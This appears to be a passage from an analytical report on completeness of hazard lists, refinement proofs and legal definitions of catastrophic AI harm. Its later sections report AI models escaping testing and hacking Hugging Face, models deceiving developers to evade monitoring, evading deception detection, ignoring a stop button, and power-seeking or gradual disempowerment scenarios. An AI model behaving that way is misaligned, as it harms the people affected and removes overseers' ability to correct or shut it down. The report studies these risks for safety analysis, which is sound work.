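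Derbyshire gives a more everyday example of the same bias. People may estimate a lower chance of being delayed tomorrow than the sum of their estimates for oversleeping, traffic and other particular causes. That wouldn't prove a bias on its own, because the sum counts a day twice if someone both oversleeps and gets stuck in traffic. The car experiment avoids this problem because the students' figures had to add up to 100.

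### Acting on "other"

A hazard list is supposed to help people prevent losses. If it includes "moisture in the tank", an inspector can measure the moisture, a designer can keep it out, and a manager can make somebody responsible for it. But an inspector can't check that a plant is free of "other causes", a designer can't build a specific safeguard against them, and anyone a manager put in charge of them couldn't tell when the job was done.

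Leveson and Thomas reject "unsafe state" as a hazard for a similar reason. An "other" category is less harmful because the list still includes the named hazards.

The residual category's place in the tree also matters, because if it sits under an event that people can detect, they can use the test for that event. For example, engineers can test helium for air and water without knowing how either got in, so they can watch for some of the events under "Chemical attack - other", much as the inspector of the gas tank could test its strength. There is no such test for "Any unanticipated problems" at the top of a tree.

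Even there, analysts can use a residual category to reserve a margin for unlisted causes. Suppose a crewed rocket may lose at most one crew in 500 flights, and experience suggests that analysts find about half the risk. The designers should then keep the risk from known causes to about one loss in 1,000 flights. If known causes already accounted for one loss in 500, any unlisted cause would put the rocket over the limit.

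The size of the residual can also help analysts decide when to stop looking for more scenarios. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) calls a set of scenarios comprehensive when the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect the conclusion about whether the system is safe. Suppose the limit on some risk is 0.001. If the known scenarios add up to 0.0004, the system is acceptable as long as the residual is no more than 0.0006. If they add up to 0.002, the system fails whatever the residual is. The criterion is clear, but it needs an upper limit on the residual, which is hard to estimate. An earlier review, *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018), found no consensus on how to interpret comprehensiveness.

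A residual category can also trigger a review. If operators file every incident under an entry on the list, those filed under "other" show where the list has gaps. Investigators can name each one, look for related causes, and count how many are filed each year. The yearly count provides the evidence missing from Kaplan and Garrick's count of zero.

Finally, a stated residual, such as a probability of 0.2 for unknown causes, records the analysts' doubt in a form that others can question. Everett and Dezfuli add that the figure can change as experience accumulates. A long run of successful tests makes frequent unknown causes less likely, though such a run has little or no effect on a standard risk assessment.

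### The EU's duty to look for unlisted risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines a fixed list of risks with a duty to look for others. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", a legal term for certain large-scale harms from the most advanced models.

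Companies that sign must assess four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also identify any other systemic risks from their model. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they do this by compiling a list based on risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, with examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The company then considers the nature and sources of each one, including the model's capabilities and tendencies, and decides which are systemic.

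CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a structured approach. It goes further than a row marked "other" because the company has to name the risks it finds. Once it has named a risk, the company follows the same basic steps as for the four specified risks. It analyses the risk, decides whether it is acceptable and, if not, takes measures to reduce it. The company must also set out who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risks.

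The Code prescribes a procedure for dealing with possible risks but gives less guidance on how to find them. It lists information for companies to consider, including serious incidents and what they know about similar models. Under one of its recitals, they should also extrapolate current trends in research and adoption. But the Code doesn't prescribe a search method such as HAZOP or a master logic diagram, or give a criterion for having searched thoroughly enough. "Risks to society" is also so broad a heading that two companies could draw up quite different lists under it.

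The NRC's guide for new reactors is more specific about the search and leaves existing lists until the end, whereas companies that follow the Code know its four risks from the start. The car experiment gives reason to worry that these companies will underestimate other risks, although their risk teams have far more time and information than students answering a questionnaire. But the fixed list prevents companies from overlooking any of the four.

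Companies must go through the whole process at least before they release a model, and must keep monitoring it afterwards. In July 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the Code, met with companies that had signed it. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, they discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessments. That information might reveal risks that nobody had listed, but only after people had started using the model.

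In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter also wrote that the AI Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. They said this left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and working out what those meant for the Office, and they recommended creating a foresight unit to do this.

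## Does a complete list stay complete when the system is described in more detail?

Engineers usually write a hazard list before they have designed the system in detail. They then add sensors, wiring, software and procedures, until the model they used for the list no longer matches what they are building.

In computer science, refinement means replacing a description with a more detailed one that should agree with it. If the two do agree, a complete hazard list stays complete for the detailed description, but a complete list of causes usually doesn't.

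### When do two descriptions agree?

Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, explains refinement with two digital clocks. The first shows only the hour, and the second also shows the minutes. If you put tape over the minutes, the second clock shows 7 for an hour, then 8, so it behaves like the first, as long as the first clock's specification allows steps in which the hour stays the same.

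A third clock changes its two displays one at a time, so between 7:59 and 8:00 it briefly shows 7:00. The second clock never goes from 7:59 back to 7:00, so the two seem inconsistent. Lamport solves this by counting the brief 7:00 as 7:59 until the hour changes. Because the third clock also shows 7:00 at seven o'clock, its state has to include whether a change is in progress.

Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, call a rule of this kind a refinement mapping. Let A be the abstract model and C the detailed one, and let f be a rule that assigns a state of A to each state of C. Then C refines A under f if:

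For every run c0, c1, c2, … of C, the sequence f(c0), f(c1), f(c2), … is a run of A, ignoring repeated states.

If no run of A reaches a bad state, then no run of C reaches a state that f maps to a bad one, because f would turn such a run into a run of A that reaches a bad state.

The same argument works for hazard lists. Suppose a list is complete relative to A and a set of losses. A state of C counts as a hazard or a loss if f maps it to one. If a run of C reaches a loss, the corresponding run of A does too, so the run of A passes through a listed hazard first. The run of C therefore also passes through that hazard first, and the list is complete relative to C.

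For air traffic control, f can keep only aircraft positions. Engineers can then add radios, radar and pilots to the model without proving again that a loss of separation comes before every collision.

The proof requires f to cover every detailed behaviour. Lamport makes this a separate condition, because otherwise one could "cheat" with a rule that no behaviour satisfies. An analyst can also break this condition by accident. Ladkin's railway model, for example, has no state for a train that lies across three blocks, so the proof doesn't apply if the detailed model includes such a train.

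The book chapter *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* has an example from car electronics. An abstract description of a car's communication network represents a message as ones and zeros, but on the wire the message is a varying voltage. If the voltage is near the boundary between one and zero, one device may read it as a one while another reads it as a zero, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. If the abstract model gives each message a single content, it has no state that represents this fault.

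The mapping also has to preserve whatever matters for the loss. Suppose a nurse due to give a medicine at eight o'clock glances at the third clock at the wrong moment and sees 7:00. Lamport's rule interprets this as 7:59, so the interpreted time still never goes backwards. But the nurse reads the display, so an analyst worried about misread clocks needs a mapping that leaves the display unchanged. Under that mapping, the third clock does not refine the second.

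### Starting from something almost trivial

Ladkin's method, Ontological Analysis, uses refinement to answer the completeness question. The analyst starts with a description so simple that its completeness is nearly obvious, and lists its objects, their properties and the relations between them. The analyst uses this vocabulary to search for hazards, for example with HAZOP. The analyst then adds a little detail, defines the old terms in the new vocabulary, proves that the new description refines the old one, and searches again. If every proof is correct, any remaining doubt about the completeness of the original requirements concerns only the first description, which is short enough to examine closely.

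Ladkin had tried the refinement part in the mid-1990s on RLP1, a mobile-phone protocol for transmitting data over a radio link. People commonly thought of properties the protocol should have and proved each one, but they had no way to tell whether their list was complete. His group instead started from a queue, which releases items in the order they entered. His colleague Dirk Henkel wrote a series of increasingly detailed specifications leading from the queue to the protocol, and proved each step by hand in about 100 pages.

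The group's partners in Montreal also used refinement. In *A TLA solution to the specification and verification of the RLP1 retransmission protocol* (1997), Mokkedem, Ferguson and de Johnston started from an abstract version of a standard technique for resending lost data and proved each refinement down to a model of RLP1. A program checked most of their proof steps.

The protocol suited the method unusually well because reliable transmission is a queue, but the work still took a hundred pages. Ladkin also writes that he needed a year and some help to become fluent in the formal language, and he acknowledges that other cases may not be so easy.

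In *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin (2009) describe a later project that applied the method to the safety of lightly used German railway lines that have no signals, where a dispatcher keeps trains apart by exchanging messages with their crews. The first description contains only trains, blocks and three relations. A train can be in a block, may occupy it under the dispatcher's responsibility, or, in special cases, may occupy it under local responsibility.

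Sieker listed 256 statements in this vocabulary about two trains and a block. Removing logically equivalent statements left a couple of dozen, and applying knowledge of railways reduced those to six safety rules. One rule is that if a train is in a block, no other train may occupy that block under the dispatcher's responsibility.

The figure of 256 must depend on some simplification. Two trains and three relations give six yes-or-no facts, which have 64 combinations. A statement can allow or exclude each combination, so there are 2 to the power of 64 possible statements. The six rules are complete only if the simplification left out nothing that matters. They also allow two trains to share a block if both are there under local responsibility, so they don't rule out every collision.

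Later descriptions added stations, permission to enter a block, and the messages between the dispatcher and the trains. A new hazard appeared in the third description, in which two trains have clearance for the same block at the same time. The first description could not have included this hazard because it had no word for clearance. The project ended with program code, and a specialist proved that the code matched the last description. According to Stuphorn and colleagues, the remaining risk came from the compiler, the hardware, the communications and the people using the system, not from the logic of the program.

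The other case study, a communication network for cars, started with a vocabulary of 14 terms. The analysts combined each term with 13 HAZOP prompts, such as "more", "late" and "reverse". This gave 182 possible deviations, of which 59 made sense. The original vocabulary could express only about 32% of the deviations they had found. By the third round it had grown to 54 terms and could express 95%. A list could have been complete relative to the first vocabulary and still have left out about two thirds of the deviations the analysts had already found.

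In *OHA-Beispiel* (2010), a worked example of the method on a similar network, Ladkin reports that a hazard missed at one stage is likely to turn up at a later one, though he has "no theoretical grounds for this observation". The observation is encouraging, but he could only have seen the missed hazards that did turn up. He also writes that full formal proof goes well beyond the rigour he has found helpful in such analyses. An analyst who skips the proofs still searches systematically, but loses the guarantee that the original list stays complete as detail is added.

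### A truck and a parked aircraft

Analysts who use STPA also refine hazards, though usually without proofs. One of the handbook's example hazards, H-4, is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas ask what engineers need to control to prevent this. They identify the aircraft's deceleration, acceleration and steering, and derive ten sub-hazards from these three.

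| What to control | Sub-hazards |
|---|---|
| Deceleration | Too little after landing, in an aborted take-off or while taxiing; uneven braking that turns the aircraft towards an object; braking too late in the take-off run |
| Acceleration | Too much while taxiing; uneven thrust that turns the aircraft towards an object; too little during take-off; any during landing or when parked; thrust that continues in an aborted take-off |
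| Steering | Too little to follow the taxiway or runway; steering that takes the aircraft off it |

Suppose somebody drives a truck into a parked aircraft. The aircraft is too close to another object on the ground, so H-4 has occurred. But the aircraft hasn't braked, accelerated or steered, so none of the ten sub-hazards has occurred. If designers prevented all ten, the truck could still hit the aircraft.

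It is safer to split a hazard by asking what has to change for it to occur. Asking "what must we control?" doesn't produce an exhaustive split, because the answer depends on which controls the analyst has in mind. For example, if an aircraft and an object start far enough apart, they can get too close only if at least one of them moves. Either the aircraft moves, or it stays still and the object moves. These two cases cover every possibility, and the truck belongs in the second.

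H-4 could be read as covering only aircraft that move, since trucks are part of the environment. The ten sub-hazards would then look better, but the gap would move to the list of hazards above them. A truck that hits an aircraft can injure people and damage the aircraft, and the handbook's example losses include both. Another hazard would have to cover the collision, or the analyst would have to record that it is outside the analysis and leave it to the airport. Leveson and Thomas present their question as only one way to derive sub-hazards, and they call the whole step optional.

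### New details bring new causes

Even a perfect split of H-4 would not list the causes of each sub-hazard. In 2012, an aircraft landing in Moscow in a crosswind touched down so softly that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft, from deploying. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power to stop faster. This pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

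Two of the ten sub-hazards, too little deceleration after landing and acceleration during landing, describe what happened. An analyst could have listed both before anyone decided how the aircraft would detect a landing, but could have listed the soft touchdown as a cause only after the system description included the switches.

Some details also reveal connections between parts that looked separate. Suppose a car has two computers, each able to apply the brakes, and the hazard is that neither does. In the abstract description, this happens only if both computers fail. The wiring diagram shows that they share a power supply, so a single fault in the supply can stop both.

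This need not contradict the abstract description. If that description allows both computers to fail together, f maps the loss of power to that state, and the hazard list is still complete. But the list of causes needs a new entry, and designers who were relying on the two failures being separate have to reconsider their design. If the abstract model had allowed only one computer to fail at a time, the loss of power would have had no counterpart in it, and an analyst attempting the refinement proof would have discovered the problem when the proof failed.

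Heat and physical proximity can connect parts in the same way. Two computers in one cabinet may both overheat when its fan stops, and a fire can burn through two cables that share a duct. An analyst may need the layout drawings to find such connections.

Timing adds causes that depend on the design. One hazard in Ladkin's car network is the loss of a message. If each device transmits whenever the wire seems free, two messages can collide and both be lost. Engineers can prevent this by giving each device its own time slot, but then the devices need synchronised clocks, and a clock that drifts can cause a collision. The hazard is the same in both designs, but the causes differ. Before the engineers chose a design, an analyst could have listed the causes for each without knowing which list would apply.

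### Why secrets can leak

The proof that bad states stay out of reach works by checking one run at a time. Some requirements involve comparing several runs, and ordinary refinement can break them. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, gives an example. Let h be a secret that is either 0 or 1, and let v be a number that everyone can see:

Specification: set v to 0 or 1.

Implementation: set v to h.

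The implementation is a correct refinement in the ordinary sense because it always sets v to 0 or 1, but it reveals the secret, h. The specification allows four pairs of h and v, so someone who sees v learns nothing about h. The implementation removes the two pairs in which h and v differ, so anyone who sees v knows h.

Removing runs can't make a bad state reachable, but it can destroy secrecy. A secret is safe only if, whatever an observer sees, the system has another run that looks the same but has a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use the title word for requirements like this on whole sets of runs. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, confirm that a simple condition is enough to ensure that ordinary properties still hold in an implementation, whereas hyperproperties need further analysis.

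This matters for hazard analysis because Leveson and Thomas include leaks of sensitive information among their example losses. The report's definition of relative completeness treats a loss as a state, but the values of h and v don't determine whether a secret has leaked. When both are 1, the observer may or may not know the secret.

Morgan solves this by adding to the state the set of values that h could still have, as far as the observer can tell. This set is {0, 1} after the specification runs, but contains only the true value after the implementation runs. Morgan accepts a refinement only if it never shrinks this set, so he rejects the implementation. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) uses the same idea to find conditions for secure refinement, with a flight radar system as the example.

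The problem also arises in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how programs running on several processors send each other messages through queues. Suppose program 1 may send information to program 2, but program 2 must not send any back. Ordinary refinement can preserve the rule that a queue never holds more messages than its capacity when the system is described in more detail. But if program 1 gets an error whenever program 2's queue is full, program 2 can signal to program 1 by emptying the queue or leaving it full.

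A second leak occurs because the system raises a counter before checking whether a message is allowed. If the message isn't allowed, the system lowers the counter again, but a program on another processor can see the change in the meantime. A proof that compares only the states before and after the whole operation will miss this. Earlier work had reported both leaks in the standard's single-processor version, and Sun and colleagues found them in the multi-processor version too.

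They proved a revised version secure by also checking the steps in between. Each detailed step must either leave every observer's view unchanged or match an abstract step that has the same status under the security policy. When the queue is full, the revised system discards the message and no longer notifies the sender. This stops the leak, but where a lost message is a hazard, as in the car network, the fix could contribute to another loss.

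### What has to be done again?

Except for requirements like secrecy, a hazard list still applies when the system is described in more detail, because engineers can test any detailed state against it. They can do this when hazards are described "regardless of the cause", as Leveson and Thomas advise. For example, an airport can measure the distance between an aircraft and the nearest truck without knowing whether the driver was distracted or the brakes failed. If the distance is too small, the system is in a hazardous state, even if no list includes the cause.

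The analyst still has to check that the mapping covers the new description. For example, a designer might add a lithium battery as a backup power supply. If the abstract model has no state in which something catches fire, the original proof doesn't cover a battery fire. The analyst then has to extend the model and check the hazard list again.

A list of causes that was complete for the sketch is only a starting point for the detailed design, so the search for causes has to start again at each level. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) makes a related point about specifications. Refinement is meant to preserve the properties a specification describes, but not properties of the specification itself, such as its completeness.

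The Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which adapts STPA to software, suggests further analysis at a higher or lower level when a constraint is hard to state specifically. This can mean a new STPA with a different control structure and different hazards or losses. The glossary also notes that the losses may make sense only at a higher level, since software can't hurt anyone until it runs in something like a car. *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety* (Schaber, Mashkoor and Leuschel, 2024) combines STPA with step-by-step refinement and a formal description of how the subsystems depend on one another.

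If an airport replaces its baggage trucks with driverless ones, H-4 still applies as written. But the airport needs a new analysis of how a truck could hit an aircraft, because software that misclassifies a wing as open space has replaced distracted drivers among the possible causes.

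## Can catastrophic losses from AI be defined precisely enough to start from?

Every method described so far must start from a stated set of losses. For a nuclear reactor, stating them is fairly easy, because the main loss is a release of radioactive material, which engineers can measure. But people who worry about catastrophes from AI mean anything from a cyberattack to humanity slowly losing control over its future.

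Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU, as well as the AI company OpenAI, have defined catastrophic harms from AI. Some of these definitions are precise enough to start an analysis from, at least for sudden harms that kill many people or cause large financial losses. They work less well when people and software both contribute to a harm, and hardly at all when the harm builds up slowly.

### What does a usable definition need?

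Suppose a town council wants its reservoir never to "run dry". Engineers need a measurement, such as a gauge reading, and a threshold, such as 5% of capacity, to define "dry". They need a time span, since one low reading may not matter but a month of them does. They also need a rule for distinguishing the dam operators' mistakes from a drought. Someone must have the authority to make these choices, because the water company might accept a lower threshold than the people who drink the water.

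A definition of catastrophic AI harm needs the same five things. For a harm measured in money, let dᵢ be the damage from incident i, and let aᵢ be 1 if the rule attributes that incident to AI and 0 if it doesn't. With a threshold θ, a loss can be defined in two ways:

Single incident: aᵢ × dᵢ > θ for at least one incident i

Total over a period: Σᵢ (aᵢ × dᵢ) > θ, adding up every incident in the period

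Suppose θ is $1 billion, and AI systems carry out 20 thefts of $100 million each in one year. The $2 billion total counts as a loss if we add up the year's thefts, but no single theft does.

### The current definitions

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the final text in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

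The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk". The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains no change to this definition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm".

| Definition | Test and threshold | Time span | Link to AI | Who chose it |
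|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | A single incident | The developer's activities "materially contribute", and a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control | California's lawmakers |
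| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but a developer may argue that someone or something else is responsible | New York's lawmakers |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; no number | None | The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale | EU lawmakers |
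| Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None | None in the definition itself | OpenAI |

The American thresholds are political choices. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. New York's Act started at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), before lawmakers brought it into line with California's law. Analysts with the same evidence could defend different thresholds, so a hazard analysis has to take its threshold from someone with the authority to choose it.

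The required link between AI and the harm also changed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that an earlier RAISE bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A material contribution is easier to show, since an act can contribute to a harm without making it probable.

The same summary lists SB 53's harm threshold and its three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough to count as a catastrophe. The law requires both the harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. If an analyst used the summary as a loss set, a model's escape from its developer's control would count as a catastrophe even if the model did nothing else.

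OpenAI gives a further definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and EU rules. Its example of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The example leaves out serious injuries, so an incident that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would pass SB 53's threshold but would not match OpenAI's example. When OpenAI published this framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). It therefore works with two financial thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 200. OpenAI says it set the higher one, in the Preparedness Framework, to make sure that the most severe risks get enough attention.

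California may still tighten its rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor ordered state agencies in September to develop safety regulations for AI. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model", but not of its definition of catastrophic risk.

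### Three test cases

The table shows how each definition applies to a large theft in which the attackers hijacked an AI tool, a break-in by an AI agent that did little damage, and a slow loss of human influence. It treats the RAISE Act as if it were already in force.

| Definition | Binance theft | Low-damage breach | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large enough, but attribution probably excludes it | Not a catastrophic loss, but possibly a reportable incident | Excluded |
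| EU AI Act | Depends on attribution | Possible evidence of a systemic risk | Possibly included, depending on attribution |
| Preparedness Framework | Excluded, too small | Excluded, too small | Excluded unless it also kills thousands or costs hundreds of billions of dollars |

**The Binance theft.** *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how attackers spent five months getting into the systems of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. In June 2026 an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, ran a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start moving the money.

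Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, puts the total stolen at $6.34 billion, of which Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion. The remaining $3.49 billion is well over SB 53's threshold, and the law counts intangible property. Whether the theft was a single incident is less clear, because Binance called it "not a single isolated breach", but the stolen bitcoin alone was worth $1.4 billion. MultiState quotes an earlier draft of SB 53 that also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have removed most of the doubt.

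Attribution is harder. Neither Constantin nor Greig identifies the model behind the tool, so it may not have been a frontier model. Even if it was, people directed the attack, and SB 53 covers cyberattacks and thefts only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. It seems more natural to say that the attackers took control of the tool, though one could argue that it evaded the control of Binance, its proper user.

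The tool's contribution also has to be material. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that none of the other steps required a model. Removing the tool might have prevented the entire $6.34 billion loss if it was the attackers' only route to the two developers' computers, but might have changed nothing if they had another. Under an attribution rule, all, none or part of the loss could be attributed to the tool, and the phrase "materially contribute" leaves a court to decide which.

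The same question arises under the EU definition. Binance's losses might be large enough to affect the EU market, but the risk also has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker tool with access to the right computers might have been just as useful to the attackers. Attribution doesn't matter under the Preparedness Framework, because $6.34 billion is too small to qualify, at about 3% of even $200 billion.

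The case also shows a problem with using SB 53 as a loss definition. The three kinds of conduct it lists are ways a harm could come about, so in hazard analysis they belong below losses, among the hazards and causes. Binance's customers would be no better off if a person had supervised the theft. An analyst could define the loss as "more than $1 billion in lost property, with a material contribution from a frontier model" and then test whether the three kinds of conduct form a complete list of hazards. They don't, because a person can use a model to help carry out a theft that large without the model acting unsupervised or evading anyone's control. OpenAI's newer framework covers this path, because its cyberattack category includes making attacks easier for criminals.

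OpenAI's models escaped from testing in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the breach. A similar breach that injured nobody and cost a few million dollars to repair would fall far below every numerical threshold in the table.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", one type of which involves no harm. This type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or other controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that escaped its developer's control without deceiving anyone would not have to be reported under this heading. The rule exempts evaluations designed to provoke such deception. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

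It is reasonable to leave such a breach out of the loss set. It still belongs on the hazard list, however little damage it did, because an agent that can break into one company could perhaps break into a hospital. The legal definitions allow for this, since they define a risk of great harm, and a harmless breach can be evidence of such a risk. The EU's definition of systemic risk also doesn't require any damage to have happened yet.

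Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose their influence without any AI system attacking them. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in more and more of these roles, this incentive weakens. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to worry about a general strike.

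Suppose this happens over 30 years, and that by the end people can no longer change how their institutions behave. SB 53 excludes the outcome because no single incident produced it. The Preparedness Framework measures severe harm in deaths, injuries and economic damage, and the economy might grow throughout. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the framework's five criteria for deciding which capabilities matter, including that the danger must be immediate or irreversible. A slow loss could meet that criterion by being irreversible, but it would still have to count as severe.

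The EU definition could cover this case, since it mentions society as a whole and has no time limit. But the risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. If thousands of employers each replace some of their staff, many of them with cheap and unremarkable software, it is hard to attribute the harm to a particular model. Each employer's contribution may be too small to matter on its own, although together they produce the whole effect.

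### Is loss of control a loss?

SB 53 does not define "loss of control" and treats it as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a model escapes control and destroys $500 million worth of data but injures nobody. The damage is too small to count as a catastrophe, so the developer has to report the incident only if the model also used deception in the way described above.

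OpenAI's newer framework defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It divides these risks into three tiers according to the model's capabilities. A model in the lowest tier behaves deceptively only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade many methods of detecting deception. In the highest tier, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory.

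The tiers measure what a model could do, so they don't show whether anyone has lost control of it. A model in the highest tier might obey every instruction for years. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) instead grades the outcome by its severity and duration, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of losing control. AI systems may actively undermine human control, or people may hand over decisions to systems that are too fast or complicated to oversee.

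Whether loss of control is a loss, a hazard or a cause depends on the analysis, so none of these definitions settles it. If an AI agent controls the valves in a chemical plant and stops obeying its operators, an analyst of the plant would list this as one cause of a gas release, alongside stuck valves. For the company that built the agent, its failure to stop when told to is a hazard. An agent like this may be harmless while sorting photographs, but it could do a lot of harm if it had access to a bank.

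To decide whether loss of control is a loss as well as a hazard, one can ask whether people would mind it if nothing else followed. Few would mind if an agent ignored the stop button for ten minutes while sorting photographs, but many would mind if humanity could never again overrule its machines, even if the machines kept everyone healthy and rich. It therefore makes sense to treat a recoverable loss of control as a hazard and a permanent one as a loss. Treating the recoverable kind as a hazard also makes it testable, because an engineer can press the stop button and time how long the agent takes to stop, whatever causes a delay.

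"Permanent" is hard to test, though. A chess player can be in a lost position for 20 moves before either player notices, and a stronger player might have noticed at once. In terms of a system model M, let K be the set of states in which people are in control. Then:

A state s is a permanent loss of control if no run of M that starts at s ever reaches K.

This definition is exact, but which states count as losses now depends on the model, M. If M leaves out a way of regaining control, such as cutting the power to a data centre, some states will count as permanent losses when they aren't. If M includes a power switch that wouldn't work in practice, the analyst will overlook real losses. By contrast, anyone can recognise an aircraft collision without a model of air traffic control.

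### Are three kinds of loss enough?

One could try to avoid most of these difficulties by counting only mass death, enormous damage and the irreversible disempowerment of humanity as losses. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) doesn't discuss hazard lists, but his argument relies on similar outcomes. He asks whether AI systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend would do more than $1 trillion of damage, and then whether their power-seeking would grow until almost all of humanity had permanently lost power.

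A short list of losses is easier to agree on, because people who disagree about fairness or privacy can still agree that they don't want a war that kills millions. An analyst can also work with losses at this level without describing every route to them, just as a single hazard, loss of separation between aircraft, covers every mid-air collision. If a smaller harm such as mass unemployment leads to one of the three losses, it belongs below that loss in the analysis, as a hazard or a cause.

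Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that the criteria for safety are vague and contested when AI enters complicated social settings. They argue that mathematics alone can't remove this vagueness, and that the people affected have to deliberate about what should count as safe. On this view, an analyst who fixes the losses in advance has already taken sides in a political argument. The gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues makes the losses even harder to define, because people's values may change along with their institutions, and by the end they may not regard what happened as a loss.

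Carlsmith keeps the value judgement separate from the definition of disempowerment. One of his six premises is that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and he gives this a probability of 95% rather than treating it as true by definition. Someone who thought that AI systems would govern better than people might reject the premise.

The two objections, that harms can be gradual and that values are contested, need different answers.

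A hazard list can be complete even when the change that leads to a loss is gradual. Suppose x measures human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, people agree that a loss occurs when x falls below 0.5, and the hazard is defined as x falling below 0.7. If x starts above 0.7 and never drops by more than 0.2 at a time, it can't reach the loss without passing through the hazard. This is the same argument as for two aircraft that move continuously. Gradual change even helps, because it leaves time between the hazard and the loss. The single-incident rule in SB 53 excludes slow harms, but a definition based on a running total would include them.

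The difficulty is choosing x. Suppose an analyst combines the share of national income that people earn by working with the share of government decisions that an official can overturn. After 30 years the first has fallen to 0.3 and the second is 0.9. With equal weights, x is 0.6, which doesn't count as a loss. If work has a weight of 0.8 and government decisions 0.2, x = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, which does. The analyst couldn't determine the right weights by collecting more data.

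Broader wording can hide this choice. "People permanently lose meaningful influence over their institutions" covers the case that SB 53 leaves out. But two people looking at the same country could still disagree about whether the loss had occurred, because each would have to choose their own weights to decide what counts as "meaningful". The EU's phrase "society as a whole" is vague in the same way.

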